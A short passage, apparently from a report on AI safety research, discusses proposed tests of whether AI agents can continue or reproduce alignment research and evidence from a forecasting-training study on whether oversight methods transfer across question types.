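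Other possible tests are closer to safety research. Redwood notes that two research groups, MIRI and CLR, have unpublished conceptual work that an AI could try to reproduce or improve. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving AI agents the notes and code from partway through a completed research project, and comparing how they continue it with what people did. Researchers could also have non-experts work on finished research problems with AI help, to learn which ways of reviewing the work lead to correct results. For conceptual work, however, the answer key consists of other researchers' conclusions, which may be wrong.

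The closest published evidence on transfer is mixed, and it concerns forecasters rather than overseers. When Chandak and colleagues trained a small model on forecasting questions, it also became better calibrated on three sets of factual and academic questions, which involve no forecasting. But training it only on forecasting questions with short written answers did not improve its forecasts on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, which required training on both kinds. A small model's training may be a poor guide to how well oversight methods transfer, but the result is a reason to test each new kind of question instead of assuming that success on one kind will extend to the next.
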